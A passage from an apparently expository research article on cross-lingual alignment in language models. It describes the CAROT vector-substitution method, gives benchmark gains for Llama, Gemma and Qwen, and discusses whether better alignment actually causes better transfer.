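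2. Split each token's vector into a part that identifies the language and a remainder from which no linear classifier can identify it.
3. Match the Japanese remainders with the English ones using optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance. Tokens with no counterpart, such as the Japanese topic marker *wa*, can stay unmatched.
4. Replace each matched Japanese remainder with a weighted average of English ones, add the Japanese part back, and let the model continue.

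The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change, averaged over five to nine languages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 48.4 → 49.8 | 49.4 → 51.8 | 56.8 → 59.6 |
| Recall of facts | 68.4 → 73.3 | 67.5 → 75.8 | 56.8 → 68.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.7 → 81.9 | 64.2 → 66.0 | 62.3 → 62.5 |
| XQuAD | 35.0 → 41.2 | 21.9 → 26.0 | 45.5 → 45.6 |

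Qwen's recall of facts improved the most, by 11.2 points, while two of Qwen's other gains were close to zero. A simpler method that shifts every vector towards English by the same amount lowered Llama's general-knowledge score from 48.4% to 43.8%. Moving vectors closer to English is therefore not enough to improve transfer, and it matters which parts of the vector change.

CAROT needs an English translation of every question, so the altered model receives information that the original lacks. If a model handles the English version better, importing vectors from that version should help for that reason alone. Asking the question directly in English would be a useful comparison, but the main results don't include it.

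Yamamoto and colleagues also trained models to produce the altered vectors, so that using the models doesn't require translations. This version was the most accurate of three methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, though its gains were smaller. Alignment training can also give worse results than ordinary fine-tuning in the languages it was meant to help. On recall of facts in languages outside the fine-tuning data, ordinary fine-tuning scored 54.3% with Llama and 51.6% with Qwen. CAROT scored 56.1% and 45.0%, and the middle-layer method of Liu and Niehues scored 47.0% and 40.9%.

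### Why alignment and transfer can come apart

Alignment and transfer may be correlated because both depend on how much text in a language the model was trained on. A model trained on plenty of Spanish text will probably align Spanish well with English and also do well on Spanish tasks. This would explain why the correlations hold across languages and models but weaken among runs of the same model. It can't easily explain why Arabic part-of-speech labelling improved after Gaschi and colleagues trained on word pairs, since the amount of ordinary Arabic text in the original training was the same. But the word pairs also gave the model a lot of new information, so alignment was not the only thing that changed.

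Alignment may also be necessary for transfer but not sufficient. Some alignment is necessary almost by definition, because a fixed classifier can work in a second language only if that language's vectors have suitable values along the directions the classifier uses. It may not be sufficient because the model must also be able to express the answer, as the Othello models show. This explanation fits tasks that involve writing better than it fits XNLI, where the answers are the same in every language and extra alignment still didn't help.

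The scores may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the first coordinate of a sentence's vector represents whether the sentence is positive or negative, the second represents its topic, and topic varies much more. A classifier trained on English labels a sentence positive if its first coordinate is above zero.

| | Positive sentence | Negative sentence | Retrieval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
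| English | (1, −5) | (−1, 5) | | 2 of 2 |
| German, model A | (−1, −5) | (1, 5) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| German, model B | (1, 5) | (−1, −5) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In principle, every German sentence could be closest to its translation while the classifier mislabels all of them, or retrieval could always fail while the classifier is always right. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but a retrieval score depends mainly on the directions in which embeddings vary most, and a task may depend on other directions. That would explain why Veitsman and colleagues found similar retrieval gains but different effects on topic classification and part-of-speech tagging.

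The choice of layer can mislead in the same way. Von Rad and colleagues increased alignment mostly in layers 0 to 8, while layers 9 to 15 were already well aligned under every tokenizer. A classifier that reads the last layers might gain little from the change, even if it depends heavily on alignment in those layers.

In a better test, researchers would first train the classifier in English and then measure alignment only along the directions it uses, at the layer it takes as input. They could then improve alignment in those directions for one group of models and in unrelated directions for another, using the same translated sentences for both. If only the first group transferred better, neither a common cause nor the extra text could explain the difference.
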